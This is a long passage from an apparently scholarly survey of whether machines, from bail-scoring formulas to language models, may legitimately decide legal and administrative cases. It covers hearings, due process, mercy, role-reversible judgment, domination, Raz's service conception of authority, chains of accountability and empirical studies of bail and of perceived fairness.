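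There may still be a difference between kinds of evidence. Huq discusses an example from the philosopher Martin Smith, about a laptop that shows a blue screen nine-tenths of the time. The owner, who is out, believes the screen is blue now because it usually is. A friend who walks past believes the same because it looks blue to her. If the screen was in fact red, the owner was merely unlucky, but the friend's mistake would need an explanation, perhaps poor eyesight, because her belief, unlike his, depended on the colour of the screen at the time. Similarly, a court that convicted men of burglary because most men on their street were burglars would convict even a man who had never committed burglary.

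Huq accepts that this matters when a court blames someone for a past act, since people have no reason to obey the law if the court will punish them anyway. But he thinks that only the state has an interest in deterrence, so the individual has no complaint. This seems hasty, because the man who stayed at home can surely complain that nothing he did could have saved him. Huq is more convincing when he points out that governments mostly use machines to make predictions. Nobody can check in advance whether the woman will turn up to next month's hearing, so the magistrate is in the same position as the laptop's owner.

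Loi and colleagues argue that predicting what someone will do need not disrespect her ability to choose, because people can be predictable and still act freely, unless free will requires that nothing influences our choices. They also compare two imaginary tools for predicting reoffending. One uses income and postcode, while the other uses stress hormones and heart rate, which reveal an impulsive temperament. Both ignore the person's capacity to deliberate, yet many people would find the second less troubling. If so, their objection to the first is probably not that it disrespects choice.

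### The misleading record

Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, defends the more demanding idea of *individual justice*, which means assessing each case on its own merits, without comparing it to earlier cases or generalising from them. He argues that only human judgment can meaningfully serve it. Schauer would say that nobody can judge without generalising. But a weaker version of Binns's idea survives this objection, namely that someone must be able to notice when a case differs from the others in a way that no rule provides for. That person will still rely on general beliefs about the world, but nobody need have selected those beliefs in advance.

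Suppose the woman's file correctly lists three convictions for shoplifting, but her husband made her steal and beat her if she came home with nothing. He died last year. She was too frightened to mention him at the time, so he does not appear in the file. Someone with three convictions is usually more likely to offend again, but the cause of her crimes is gone. A magistrate who hears this can see why it matters even if she has never met a similar case, because she knows something about fear. The formula will add points for the convictions whatever the woman says. Its designers could add a question about violent husbands, but the next defendant may have a reason that no question covers.

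A language model could take the husband's story into account if someone put it in the file, though it might do so as rigidly as the models Katz and Zamir tested. But that is a doubt about the quality of present models, and Binns needs a stronger argument than the example of the formula to show that *only* human judgment will do.

In the equal-outcome comparison, the magistrate hears about the husband and detains the woman anyway, perhaps because the new burglary happened after he died. The woman can still say that the magistrate might have released her if the dates had been different, whereas the formula could not have. That difference is real, although hypothetical. But if the formula misses unusual cases that the magistrate would catch and is still as reliable overall, it must get other cases right that the magistrate would get wrong, and the people in those cases have claims too.

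In 1954, the psychologist Paul Meehl gave a simple example of when to override a formula. It might predict that a certain professor will go to the cinema on Friday, but anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction. However, people who are allowed to override a formula tend to find exceptions too often. Huq cites two studies in which probation officers could adjust the results of a risk assessment, and their adjustments made the predictions less accurate overall. He also notes that after the US Supreme Court freed judges from binding sentencing guidelines in 2005, the differences between individual judges' sentences grew sharply. He concedes that these differences do not prove injustice, since whether they are unjust depends on the purpose of punishment.

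Huq applies this to Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman whom an automated background check wrongly flagged when she applied for housing assistance. A conscientious official investigated and found the mistake. Letting everyone in Taylor's position explain herself to such an official seems obviously right, but it would also bring appeals from a second group that Huq imagines, the "Elizabeth Taylors", whom the program correctly refused. Some of them will lie, and the official cannot always tell. People with money and education may be more likely to appeal than people with good reasons. If an Elizabeth wins her appeal, she may take a home that another family needed. Huq would therefore rather improve the program than correct its results one at a time.

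This argument works well for Catherine Taylor, whose record was wrong, because better data would prevent the same mistake in future. It is less convincing for the woman whose record is accurate but misleading. More data on past defendants will not reveal what her husband did if nobody has asked about such things. Huq could reply that the reason may not be legally relevant. Some rules fix in advance which facts count. A driver's unusual reasons for speeding, for example, make no difference to whether he broke the speed limit. His complaint should be about the rule, since a human who applied it faithfully would have to ignore his reasons too. But detention usually depends in law on how likely someone is to flee or reoffend, and the husband's death is plainly relevant to that.

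### What a hearing is for

The woman's reason can help her only if she has a chance to give it. A hearing has *instrumental* value if it makes the right result more likely, as it would here. It has *intrinsic* value if the court owes it to her even when it could not affect the result. Only intrinsic value could support an objection to a machine that is as accurate as a court with hearings.

American law treats a hearing as part of *due process*, the fair procedure that the state must follow before it takes away someone's liberty or property. In *Goss v. Lopez* (1975), the Supreme Court applied this requirement even to school suspensions of ten days or less. A pupil who denied the charge was entitled to learn what the evidence was and give his side.

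In *Inalienable Due Process in an Age of AI* (2021), the legal scholar Frank Pasquale argues that due process in all but trivial or routine cases has four core features: a chance to explain one's case, a judgment by a human decision-maker, an explanation of that judgment, and an appeal. He imagines a state that offers disabled claimants an extra $20 a month if they let a program monitor their social media accounts and stop their benefits, with no appeal, when it finds them fit for work. He thinks courts should refuse to enforce such a bargain, even if it left claimants better off on average, because vulnerable people should not face pressure to sell basic rights.

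Pasquale admits that, as far as he can tell, no highest court has decided whether a hearing must be held before a human. He thinks the requirement is implicit, because all the cases are about people confronting other people. This is weak evidence, since the judges in those cases had no machines to consider. The same reasoning would make any feature shared by past hearings, such as the use of paper, a requirement of due process.

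He also cites *Morgan v. United States* (1936), which he takes to mean that whoever hears a case must decide it. Livestock brokers in Kansas City had complained that the Secretary of Agriculture cut their fees without hearing or reading their evidence. The Supreme Court said that officials could sift the evidence for him, but that he had to consider it himself. This principle counts against some machines. If a clerk writes down what the woman says about her husband but the formula has no input for it, the hearing is a pretence. The principle counts less clearly against a language model that processes every word of the transcript.

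Pasquale mainly argues that powerful institutions owe people a chance to plead with someone who can understand, and feel, what it would be like to be imprisoned or lose benefits. This is close to Susienka's view, and it raises the same problem about magistrates who no longer feel anything. It may be more plausible to argue that a decision-maker who knows what losing a home is like will ask better questions about it. But by that argument, a machine that asked equally good questions would do as well.

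Huq doubts that taking part in a decision has enough value in itself to support a right to a human decider. He points out that most criminal defendants speak through lawyers, so the law mainly protects their choice of lawyer. Those who defend themselves must follow strict rules that they may not understand, and many defendants find an ordinary trial as hard to understand as any algorithm. Legislatures can also change a person's life without hearing from them.

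These examples show that people can participate indirectly, but not that participation is unimportant. A defendant who speaks through a lawyer still tells the lawyer what to say, and the lawyer still needs someone to listen. The legal theorist T. R. S. Allan holds that the law can claim a citizen's allegiance only if it lets the citizen take part in its judgments as an equal. Huq admits that he may not have a complete answer to this view and simply does not find it compelling.

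Psychologists have tested whether people value a hearing that cannot help them. In 1990, E. Allan Lind and colleagues gave students a task and a target. Some students could give their opinion before the experimenter set the target, some only afterwards, and others not at all. Those who spoke afterwards thought the procedure was fairer than those with no say did, but less fair than those who spoke beforehand did. So people seem to want more from a hearing than influence. But other research suggests that they resent a hearing when they think nobody is paying attention. If speaking is valuable in itself only when someone listens, the dispute about machines is partly about whether they can listen.

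Mystal, writing in The Nation (2026), argues that robot judges cannot give people the feeling that someone has listened to their argument, because they only compute. *Proceduralizing control and discretion*, an article on European rules for human oversight of AI, similarly says that lawyers regard a human encounter as essential for feeling heard. Experiments suggest a more complicated answer to whether people do feel unheard by a machine.

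### Equity and mercy

Sometimes a decision-maker hears everything, applies the law correctly, and still reaches a result that seems wrong. Aristotle thought this was bound to happen because laws are general and human affairs vary. He called the remedy *equity*, which means correcting the law in such a case to match what the lawmaker would have said about it. He compared it to the lead rulers that builders used on the island of Lesbos, which bent to fit the stone.

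*Mercy*, unlike equity, means treating someone less harshly than she deserves, out of compassion. If a city bans vehicles from a park and an ambulance drives in to reach a dying man, a judge who acquits the driver is being equitable. The driver did nothing that the ban was meant to prevent, so he is entitled to an acquittal. If a thief deserves six months and the judge gives her three because her mother is dying, the judge is being merciful. The thief can hope for the shorter sentence, but she has no right to it.

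Huq's argument that nobody has a right to mercy does not affect the case for equity. It also does not rule out a claim to be able to ask for mercy, and people are denied this if nobody can depart from a formula's result. But Huq notes that officials can sometimes be merciful after a machine has decided, as when a governor pardons a prisoner whom a court has correctly sentenced. This would work for a long sentence, but it is little use to someone in custody for three weeks, who would be released before the governor considered the request.

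A machine may not be able to show mercy. A court could program one to subtract two points from the score of any defendant with a dying parent. This might be humane, but it would be a rule, and defendants who qualified would be entitled to the reduction, whereas no one is entitled to mercy. Telling a language model to be lenient when a case file contains something moving would also create a rule, though a vaguer one. If mercy has to come from compassion, a machine without feelings cannot show it. A defendant might not care, as long as she was released on the same day. Some people would also be glad to lose human mercy, because judges may feel it more readily for defendants who remind them of their own children.

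### Noticing that the law is wrong

In 2004 Paul Cassell, a federal judge in Utah, had to sentence Weldon Angelos, a 24-year-old who had sold marijuana to an informant while carrying a gun. The law required 55 years. That day Cassell had also given 22 years to a man who beat an elderly woman to death with a log. Cassell called Angelos's sentence "unjust, cruel, and even irrational", imposed it, and asked the president to shorten it. Angelos left prison in 2016, and two years later Congress changed the law that had made his sentence so long.

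A program that calculated sentences would also have given Angelos 55 years, so his case is a natural way to compare human and automated sentencing when the outcome is the same. But the program would not have objected to the sentence, as the judge did, so the case gives some support to Susienka's worry that bad laws will go unquestioned if no judge has to apply them to the person in front of her.

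*How AI-Adjudication Disrupts Law's Ability to Facilitate Moral Perceptual Progress* (van Grunsven, 2026) offers a philosophical basis for the concern that people should be heard and judged as individuals. Van Grunsven uses *moral perception* to mean seeing other people as having minds and lives that matter, as a parent does when she notices her child shivering and wraps her up. She follows the philosopher Iris Murdoch in thinking that we never finish learning to see people properly. A fixed picture of someone is already a mistake, because people keep changing. She thinks that modern law, at its best, helps people see one another better. It arose partly from revulsion at torture by the state, and statutes such as the Americans with Disabilities Act have made some people more visible in public life. She argues that AI in the courts threatens this progress, and a risk score does look like a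 fixed picture of a person.

But people who meet face to face often misjudge each other. Van Grunsven's own example is that non-autistic people have long misread autistic people's gestures as meaningless. A magistrate could easily mistake an autistic defendant's flat voice for a lack of remorse, but a formula that didn't use the voice would not make that mistake. In a 2018 study of bail in New York, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues found that a model that reproduced judges' usual decisions from the file alone would have done better than the judges themselves. Whatever the judges noticed in the courtroom seems, on average, to have misled them. Van Grunsven also allows that technology can improve moral perception. Devices that help non-speaking people communicate, for example, have changed how others see them.

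The history of English criminal law supports both sides. Around 1800, stealing goods worth five shillings from a shop could carry the death penalty, and jurors often pretended that the goods were worth less because they saw that the law was wrong. But in 1810 Lord Ellenborough, the Lord Chief Justice, opposed a bill to abolish this penalty, even though he had faced far more thieves than any juror. His example suggests that seeing many defendants may dull a judge's perception as easily as sharpen it.

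Some of what Cassell noticed did not depend on seeing Angelos in person. He compared Angelos's sentence with those for hijacking and murder, and a program could make that comparison for every sentence in the country. Someone would still have to care about the result. Legislators and journalists could do so without sitting in court, though reading a table of sentences may move them less than seeing a young man with small children.

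### Experiments on perceived fairness

Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022), in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, tested whether ordinary people think machine judges are less fair than human ones. In the first of two experiments, in September 2020, 1,710 people from a sample designed to represent the American population each read one story about a man called John Smith. John was seeking a refund for a $2,500 camera, asking for bail on a drugs charge, or awaiting sentence for manslaughter, and he lost in every case. The researchers also varied at random whether the decider was a human or an algorithm, whether John had a hearing, and whether anyone could follow how the decision was made, which produced 24 versions. When an algorithm held the hearing, John spoke to a computer that transcribed his words and assessed his credibility and emotions.

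Participants rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7. The table shows the average effect of each change across all the stories.

| Change to the procedure | Effect on the fairness rating |
|---|---|
| An algorithm decides instead of a human | −0.466 |
| John has a hearing | +0.297 |
| People can follow how the decision came about | +0.305 |

Participants rated human judges modestly higher than algorithms, by about 8% of the scale's range. A hearing and an understandable decision together add 0.602 to the rating, more than that gap. If these effects add up, participants would rate an algorithm with both slightly above a human with neither. Chen and colleagues call this "algorithmic offsetting". It does not show that people regard the two as equals, because a human judge can also hold a hearing and give an understandable decision.

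The stories described both deciders as highly accurate, much as the equal-outcome comparison does, but participants do not seem to have believed it. An exploratory analysis suggested that the gap came more from doubts about the machine's accuracy and thoroughness than from a feeling that it could not understand John or gave him no voice. If that is right, some of the apparent objection to machines as such is an ordinary worry about mistakes. Participants also did not treat a hearing before a machine as meaningless, which counts against Mystal's claim.

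Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray found a more persistent aversion in nine earlier studies, reported in *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (2018). People objected to machines making moral decisions in driving, law, medicine and war, even when the results were good. Participants saw machines as unable to think or feel fully, which partly explained their aversion. They found a machine more acceptable when it only gave advice. In 2026 research by Nyilasy and colleagues, people preferred AI for enforcing rules that others had already settled. This suggests that people object to machines making moral choices rather than to machines having any role in morality. However, Chen and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in the fairness gap between a manslaughter sentence and a broken camera, although this explanation would predict a larger gap for the sentence.

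Both studies predate the language models that most people now use, so attitudes may have changed. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) involved 7,651 people in two experiments on sentencing, bail and arbitration. Three of its five authors also ran the original experiments, so it is not an independent replication. It added a procedure in which a human consults an algorithm's recommendation but makes the final decision. This closed the gap among white and conservative participants and narrowed it among Black liberals, even when the human hardly examined the recommendation. The researchers warn of "human-washing", in which a nominal human reviewer makes a flawed system look legitimate.

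This result shows why perceived fairness is poor evidence of actual fairness. It matters whether a magistrate thinks about the woman's case or just glances at a score and signs, but this made little difference to how fair participants thought the procedure was. They were also reading about a stranger, and might have cared more about the quality of the review if they had been facing prison themselves.

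Perceptions still matter to courts. Psychologists such as Tom Tyler have argued that people are more willing to obey the law when they think officials have treated them fairly, although Huq notes that other researchers have challenged the evidence for this. A court has a practical problem if most people think its procedures are unfair, even if they are mistaken. Surveys can also correct philosophers who claim to know how everyone feels about machines. But they cannot establish what a court owes the person in front of it. If John spoke into a disconnected microphone, believing that the algorithm was considering every word, he might rate his hearing highly, but he would lower that rating when he found out the microphone was disconnected.

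## Equality and the authority to decide

Suppose two neighbours disagree about a fence, and a retired judge from across the road hears them both and rules that one owes the other £400. A court might have ordered the same, but neither neighbour has to obey her, because nobody gave her the authority to settle their dispute. Some critics of machine deciders similarly say that a formula has no standing to rule on anyone's rights, however accurate it is.

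### Judges who can face judgment

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) trace a machine's lack of standing to judge people to inequality. In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, they argue that judgment in a democracy should be *role-reversible*, meaning that anyone who judges others should be liable to be judged in turn. A magistrate who could one day stand trial herself may look at an arrested woman and think that, with worse luck, she might have been in the woman's place. The woman can regard the magistrate's order as coming from an equal, so judging is part of how citizens rule themselves. A scoring formula will never stand trial or be jailed. They conclude that the law will be ready for robot judges when it also has robot defendants.

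The magistrate's sense of her own luck may make her more lenient. In *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) argue that role-reversibility makes mercy easier, and that nobody can automate mercy even in principle. But if the formula and the magistrate would give the same order, her feelings have not changed the result, and the main remaining complaint is about self-rule. That complaint does not apply to the resident alien, who could become a defendant in her own court.

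The argument is harder to apply to some human judges. An immigration judge who has been a citizen since birth can order deportations for thirty years without any risk of being deported herself. If judges had to be liable to the kinds of orders they issue, only foreigners could decide deportation cases and only children could judge in youth courts. Presumably a judge need only be liable to judgment under the same legal system. The immigration judge meets this standard because she could be tried for fraud.

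However, this weaker standard may not amount to much. In 1894 the French novelist Anatole France mocked the "majestic equality" of laws that forbid rich and poor alike to sleep under bridges. A judge with a house and a pension is liable to punishment under such a law, but a homeless man may doubt that she could ever be in his position. One could answer that role-reversibility is an ideal and that these courts fall short of it. Perhaps it is troubling that people who cannot be deported decide who will be. But if immigration courts already fall short of the ideal, an immigrant loses little when an equally accurate program replaces the judge. The argument from role-reversibility is more persuasive when judge and defendant run similar risks under the same law, as in a trial for dangerous driving.

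Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, accepts that human judges should be liable to judgment themselves but doubts that this has to apply to machines. He regards role-reversibility as a formal ideal that serves substantive ends, and thinks we might achieve those ends in other ways with AI judges. For example, one reason to subject human judges to the law is to stop them becoming a privileged class who punish others for what they do themselves. This reason doesn't apply to an AI judge, which commits no crimes and has no privileges to protect. His reply is good if self-rule is only a means to such ends, but if people value it for its own sake, they would lose something even under a machine that protected them perfectly from privileged judges.

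### The jury of equals

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's main example is the criminal jury. They think role-reversibility explains some of the jury's central features and is among the best reasons to keep it, though they do not claim that people invented juries for that reason. Jurors are ordinary citizens who usually serve for one case, and any of them could later be a defendant.

An American case shows that someone can object to a jury on grounds of equality without proving that it made a mistake. West Virginia once allowed only white men to serve as jurors, and such a jury convicted Taylor Strauder, a Black man, of murder. In *Strauder v. West Virginia* (1880), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction without finding that the verdict was wrong. It called the exclusion of Black people "an assertion of their inferiority". The Court also said that states could restrict juries to men, and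 a few states kept women off juries until the 1960s. A woman correctly convicted by an all-male jury could still complain that men judged women but never the reverse.

These examples support role-reversibility for human deciders, but they are a weaker argument against machine deciders. Strauder may have been wronged because white men ranked above him, or because he could never be a juror himself. If a formula were used to decide every case, no group of citizens would rank above another in this way, but all of them would lose the chance to serve on a jury. Whether that loss wrongs a defendant depends again on how much self-rule matters in itself.

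Sonali Chakravarti, an American political scientist who studies juries, gives another reason for keeping them. She discusses the 2026 film *Mercy*, in which a police officer accused of murdering his wife must lower his "guilt score" from 97.5% to 92% or an AI judge will execute him. Chakravarti argues that jurors have to consider the quality of their doubt as well as its quantity. A doubt may show that they need to discuss the evidence further, or that the evidence is not good enough. Judges say little about what "beyond a reasonable doubt" means, so each jury has to interpret the standard for itself. She quotes the legal historian James Whitman, who traced the standard to Christian jurors' fear of taking over a task that belonged to God. He suggested that a unanimous verdict comforted jurors because all twelve shared the moral responsibility.

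Sharing this burden could also leave each juror feeling too little responsibility, so that a jury convicts when a single conscientious judge would have hesitated. Juries are also hard to hold to account, since they often give no reasons and nobody can punish them for an honest mistake. Perhaps we accept this because jurors are the defendant's equals and could suffer the punishment they impose. A magistrate who judges people for a living is further from this ideal, so an argument based on juries gives the woman less reason to insist on a magistrate.

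### Subordination

The philosopher Niko Kolodny has developed a theory of complaints like the one about all-male juries. In *Towards an Analysis of Social Hierarchy* (2022), he suggests that some common political claims are claims against being inferior to another "natural individual", meaning a person rather than an organisation. On his view, someone can be inferior to another person because that person has more power or authority, or because others show that person more regard without good reason.

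A magistrate's power to jail the woman looks like a clear example of superiority. Kolodny thinks that "tempering factors" can remove the complaint, for instance when a power is limited and belongs to an office rather than to the person who holds it. But they may not remove it completely. In a small village, the officer who decides on a man's benefits may live next door, know about his debts and notice when he buys beer. A program would spare him this relationship. In *Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic Representation*, Kolodny (2025) holds that only natural individuals can be inferior or superior to one another. He is not discussing machines, but it would follow that nobody can be inferior to a formula, and that machine deciders might free people from some of the inferiority that human ones impose.

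The man no longer depends on his neighbour, but he does depend on whoever sets the program's rules, and he may not know who that is. Kolodny's theory can explain what is wrong with this. He says that if some people have more opportunity than others to influence the frameworks that shape everyone's lives, they have power over others through those frameworks. The natural remedy is equal influence. So claimants are subordinate to a contractor who sets the rules in private, but they have much less to complain about if a parliament they helped to elect sets the rules in public.

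An institution can also rank people by choosing whose cases a machine decides. Kolodny imagines a state that announces harsher and more condemnatory punishments for assaults on white people than for assaults on Black people, although both punishments deter equally well. Black people are no less safe, but the state shows them less regard. A court would do something similar if it used a formula to decide benefit claimants' cases and a judge to decide company directors' cases, even if both were equally accurate.

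Some evidence suggests that people would see it this way. In five studies of workplaces, Jago, Raveendhran and colleagues (2024) found that people think being managed by an algorithm lowers a worker's status in the eyes of others, because it suggests the work is simple. A court could avoid this insult by using the same decider for everyone.

### Domination

Philosophers in the republican tradition, which goes back to ancient Rome, would describe the danger as *domination*, or subjection to a power one cannot check. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) explains that in Roman thought slaves were not free, however much latitude their master gave them. A slave with a kind master may do as he likes, but only because the master allows it. Pettit reports that Kolodny, though sympathetic to republicanism, thinks we should object to subordination rather than domination. According to the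 Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, dominating power is in some sense unconstrained, and one person can dominate another without having total power over them.

A republican could welcome the formula. A magistrate might detain the woman for her tone of voice, so she may flatter him and hide her anger. She would have no reason to do this if a formula made the decision. John Adams wanted Massachusetts to have "a government of laws and not of men", and a published formula that nobody can change at will seems closer to this than a magistrate with wide discretion.

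A republican could equally fear the formula. If a minister can change the points overnight, every defendant is at his mercy, even if he never changes them. This objection goes further than the worry about apparent bias, because it would hold even if a fair-minded observer were certain that the minister was honest. It also applies in the equal-outcome comparison, since it concerns what the minister could do to the woman rather than what the formula did.

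Human deciders can limit such a power by refusing to cooperate. In 1670 a London jury would not convict the Quakers William Penn and William Mead, who had preached in the street. The court locked the jurors up for two nights without food and then fined them, but they did not give way. One juror, Edward Bushel, later won a ruling that judges could not punish jurors for their verdicts. A government that wanted to jail every street preacher would have needed many obedient juries, but if a formula decided the cases, it could just add points for preaching. This is a serious reason to keep people in the courts, though a country could also prevent the abuse in other ways, such as letting only parliament change the points and allowing an appeal court to strike down a change.

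The machine may also be under nobody's control. *Automatic Authorities* (Lazar 2024) begins with John Dewey's remark from 1926 that a powerful tool can become a master and work "as if possessed of a will of its own". Dewey thought this happened because the people who made the tool lacked a will. Kolodny finds it hard to make sense of domination without an identifiable person, group or thing that dominates. If officials could neither understand nor switch off a program that sent people to jail, it might therefore be odd to say that anyone dominated the prisoners. But the prisoners would need a way to challenge the program's decisions at least as much as if a minister controlled it.

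### Raz's account of authority

Even if citizens control a machine as equals, we can still ask why anyone should obey it. In *The Problem of Authority*, the legal philosopher Joseph Raz asks what could justify subjecting one's will to another's. His influential answer, the *service conception*, is that authorities should serve the people they direct. An order binds someone if she would act better on the reasons she already has by following it than by relying on her own judgment. The order should be based on those reasons, and it replaces her own assessment of them instead of adding to it.

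For example, a patient who takes several medicines has a reason to avoid poisoning herself, and will probably do better by following a pharmacist's instructions than by working out the doses herself. Raz adds that getting the right answer must be more important than deciding for oneself. An expert matchmaker therefore has no authority over whom people marry.

This account seems to favour an accurate machine. A jailer has reason to hold people who would otherwise flee or reoffend, and to release everyone else. If he would do this better by following the formula than by using his own judgment, he seems to have as much reason to obey it as to obey an equally accurate magistrate. The account is harder to apply to the woman. She has reason to attend her trial and to stay out of other people's houses, but a locked cell does not help her act on these reasons, because it takes away her choice. Raz's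 account is about the duty to obey, but a court also needs a right to use force.

It is also doubtful that a formula can be an authority in Raz's sense, since it has no will to which people could subject their own. In a 1985 essay he wrote that a directive can bind people only if it is, or is presented as, someone's view of how they ought to behave. A formula has no such view. But the officials who adopted it think courts should detain anyone with more than seven points, so perhaps the jailer is obeying the officials.

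Accuracy also does not seem to be enough for authority. Suppose the woman's neighbour writes a better formula than the court's and runs it on his laptop. The jailer would make fewer mistakes by following it, but hardly anyone would say that this gives the neighbour the right to run the jail. Raz could reply that jailers who followed different private formulas would cause chaos, so they do better overall by obeying the court. That may be right, but the same reasoning would support obeying a court set up by a dictator. *Legitimacy Democracy and Razian Authority* argues that Raz's test does not capture the conditions under which a democratic authority is legitimate. If so, a machine could pass the test and still lack the right to decide.

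Raz also requires people to be able to know that an authority is legitimate. Placani criticises his account for this condition in *Joseph Raz’s Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, but the condition is useful for judging the authority of machines. A secret formula would fail it even if it were perfectly accurate, whereas one that outsiders had audited might pass.

### The chain of authorisation

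Perhaps authority has to come from the people who are subject to it. In *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age*, Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026) argue that governments must not leave a "non-delegable core" of decisions to machines. This core covers decisions that involve fundamental rights, coercion, irreversible consequences, or moral judgment that nobody can fully specify in advance. They say a human must take part in making each of these decisions, not just supervise from a distance or review the result afterwards. On this view, the government must not let the formula decide whether to detain the woman, even if she can appeal to a magistrate the next day.

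Engin and colleagues argue that public authority is legitimate only if an unbroken chain connects it to the people it represents. Traditionally, the chain ran from a civil servant to a minister, to parliament and then to the voters. Accountability requires someone who bears responsibility and whom others can sanction, overrule or remove. Officials can inspect and audit a program, but they cannot hold it accountable in this sense, so Engin and colleagues think the chain must end in a human decider. Unlike Weizenbaum's argument, theirs does not depend on machines doing anything badly. They also warn that people are more likely to defer to a machine the better it performs, so technical progress will not solve the problem.

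One reply is that a legislature can authorise a machine just as it authorises a formula. British law already sets what many separated parents must pay for a child as a percentage of their income. The Social Security Act 1998 lets a computer make decisions about benefits as long as an official is responsible for operating it. Engin and colleagues write that a chain that ends in an algorithm has not been traced to anyone, but the chain ends there only if we start from the voters. If we start from the computer's decision, we can trace it to the official, the minister, parliament and then the voters.

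Courts consider whether anyone has authorised a machine's decision. In 2014 the Australian tax office sent a man called Pintarich a computer-generated letter saying he could clear his debt, including interest, by paying about A$839,000. He paid, but the office then said the letter was a mistake and he still owed interest. In 2018 a majority of the Federal Court's judges agreed with the office, because no official had made up their mind to waive the interest. Australian social security law, by contrast, treats a program's decision as a decision by the head of the department. This makes a person formally responsible for each decision, but as Engin and colleagues point out, it took a Royal Commission to establish who was accountable for Robodebt.

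Engin and colleagues anticipate the reply about legislatures and say that it fails for decisions in the non-delegable core, because the people who wrote the rules could not have foreseen every case. If parliament adds two points for a missed court date without thinking about parents with a child in hospital, it has not really decided what should happen to those parents. This is a good point, but parliament also appoints magistrates without knowing how they will treat such parents. It authorises the magistrates to decide, and it is not obvious why it could not authorise a language model in the same way.

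Engin and colleagues would reply that we can hold a magistrate accountable but not a model. But as with responsibility gaps, an official could agree to answer for whatever the model does. They would object, correctly, that this official does not make the decision herself. However, their argument that this matters relies on the claim that authorisation is "structurally a human relationship", which someone who thinks parliament can authorise a machine will deny.

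These arguments are more convincing about some other arrangements. If one AI system reviews another's decisions, the chain of accountability gets longer without adding anyone the woman could hold to account. The chain can also run through the wrong people. Scotland runs its own health service, but the United Kingdom's parliament controls the law on data protection and medical devices. Authority over an AI system in a Scottish hospital may therefore bypass the parliament that Scottish voters elected to run their hospitals. Putting a human in charge of each decision would not solve this problem.

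### When judges make law

A machine decider is easiest to defend when a legislature has settled the law and the machine only has to apply it. But judges also make law. For centuries, English courts accepted that a husband could not be guilty of raping his wife. In *R v R* (1991), five judges in the House of Lords held that this was no longer the law, although Parliament had not changed it. The judges were unelected, but few people now wish they had waited for a statute.

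The women this ruling protected would have welcomed it just as much from a machine. But the five judges had to live under the law they made, and a machine would not. Role-reversibility seems more important for making law than for applying it, because we usually think that people who make rules for everyone should be subject to them. Parliament could reverse a bad ruling by either kind of judge, though this often takes years.

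A country could try to avoid the problem by letting machines apply the law but not make it. A magistrate's order does not bind later courts, and a statute could give a machine's orders the same status. This would work well enough for the scoring formula, whose rules are already written down, but less well for a language model that decided every bail case in the country. If the model rejected a sick child as an excuse for missing court in five thousand cases, there would in effect be a rule against that excuse, despite the statute.

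A thousand magistrates would probably have disagreed about the excuse, and an appeal court could have settled the question in public. Engin and colleagues warn that decisions which seem acceptable one at a time can add up to a pattern for which nobody is accountable, and say that an institution must be able to see and correct such patterns. A parliamentary committee could do this for the bail model by regularly publishing the rules the model seemed to follow, so that voters could object to them.

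## Weighing the objections against better decisions

If a machine makes fewer mistakes than a magistrate, a court that keeps its magistrates will jail some people whom the machine would have released. Anyone who objects to letting machines decide has to say whether the objection justifies jailing those people.

### Fewer mistakes and shorter waits

If a formula predicts better than magistrates which defendants will return for trial, a court can release more people without more of them missing trial. A formula also takes seconds, while someone arrested on a Friday night may sit in a cell until a court opens on Monday. Results may also depend less on luck, since *Generative Gap Filling* finds that language models vary less than people do, even when the models belong to different families.

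Many disputes never reach a human decider. A tenant whose landlord keeps a £600 deposit may give up because a lawyer would cost more. Stephanos Bibas, an American federal judge quoted in The Nation, expects technology to "expand legal assistance and drive costs way down". If a machine would settle the tenant's claim fairly within a week, it hardly helps her that a human would have shown her more respect, because no human was going to hear her claim. She could still complain that the government should pay for more judges, but that complaint is about the shortage of judges, which the machine worsens only if the government uses it as an excuse to hire fewer.

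Kieffaber (2026), in *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism*, adds that people could know the law before they act. He imagines a new country where elected legislators write the laws and a state-run language model applies them. The model also gives rulings in advance, so a builder could check that her plans were legal before starting work. Kieffaber helped to build the arbitrator Arbitrus and has an interest in the idea, but advance rulings would be useful to the builder. However, a tax adviser could also use them to find loopholes, by submitting thousands of slightly different schemes until the model approved one.

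In *A Right to a Better Decision*, published in The Regulatory Review, Cary Coglianese, an American professor of law and political science, generalizes from benefits like these. Building on Huq's work, he argues that governments owe people a better decision, whether a human or a machine makes it. He suggests that human habits of judgment are also a kind of algorithm, and that we should ask which algorithm does better. He expects that people may one day claim a right to machine decisions. In *From Negative to Positive Algorithm Rights*, Coglianese and Hefter likewise think that demonstrable improvements might eventually justify a right to have the government use AI.

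Coglianese points out that eBay automatically settles disputes between buyers and sellers, and that customers who use this service are more likely to return than those who never have a dispute. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because frequent traders have more disputes and would probably have returned anyway, and anyone who dislikes eBay's decisions can shop elsewhere.

The principle is hard to reject, partly because "better" can cover many things. Huq counts due process, privacy and equality among the things that make a machine decision good. If "better" covers everything that matters about a decision, Susienka can accept the principle and say that a human decision is better because someone bears its moral weight. The principle challenges her view if "better" means only "more accurate", but then she has no reason to accept it without further argument.

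### The bail studies

Bail is a good test of whether machines decide better, because the law asks for a prediction that people can later check. But they can check it only for defendants whom a judge released. Nobody knows whether a man jailed until his trial would have come to court if released. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, dealt with this partly by using the fact that some New York judges released more people than others in similar cases. They could take the people whom lenient judges had released, have a program pick the riskiest of them to jail until the total share jailed matched a stricter judge's, and see how the rest had behaved.

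In one of the study's simulations, the program reduced crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in crime. "Crime" here mainly meant failing to return to court. These figures made the study famous, but the arrests dated from 2008 to 2013, and no court had used the program to make decisions.

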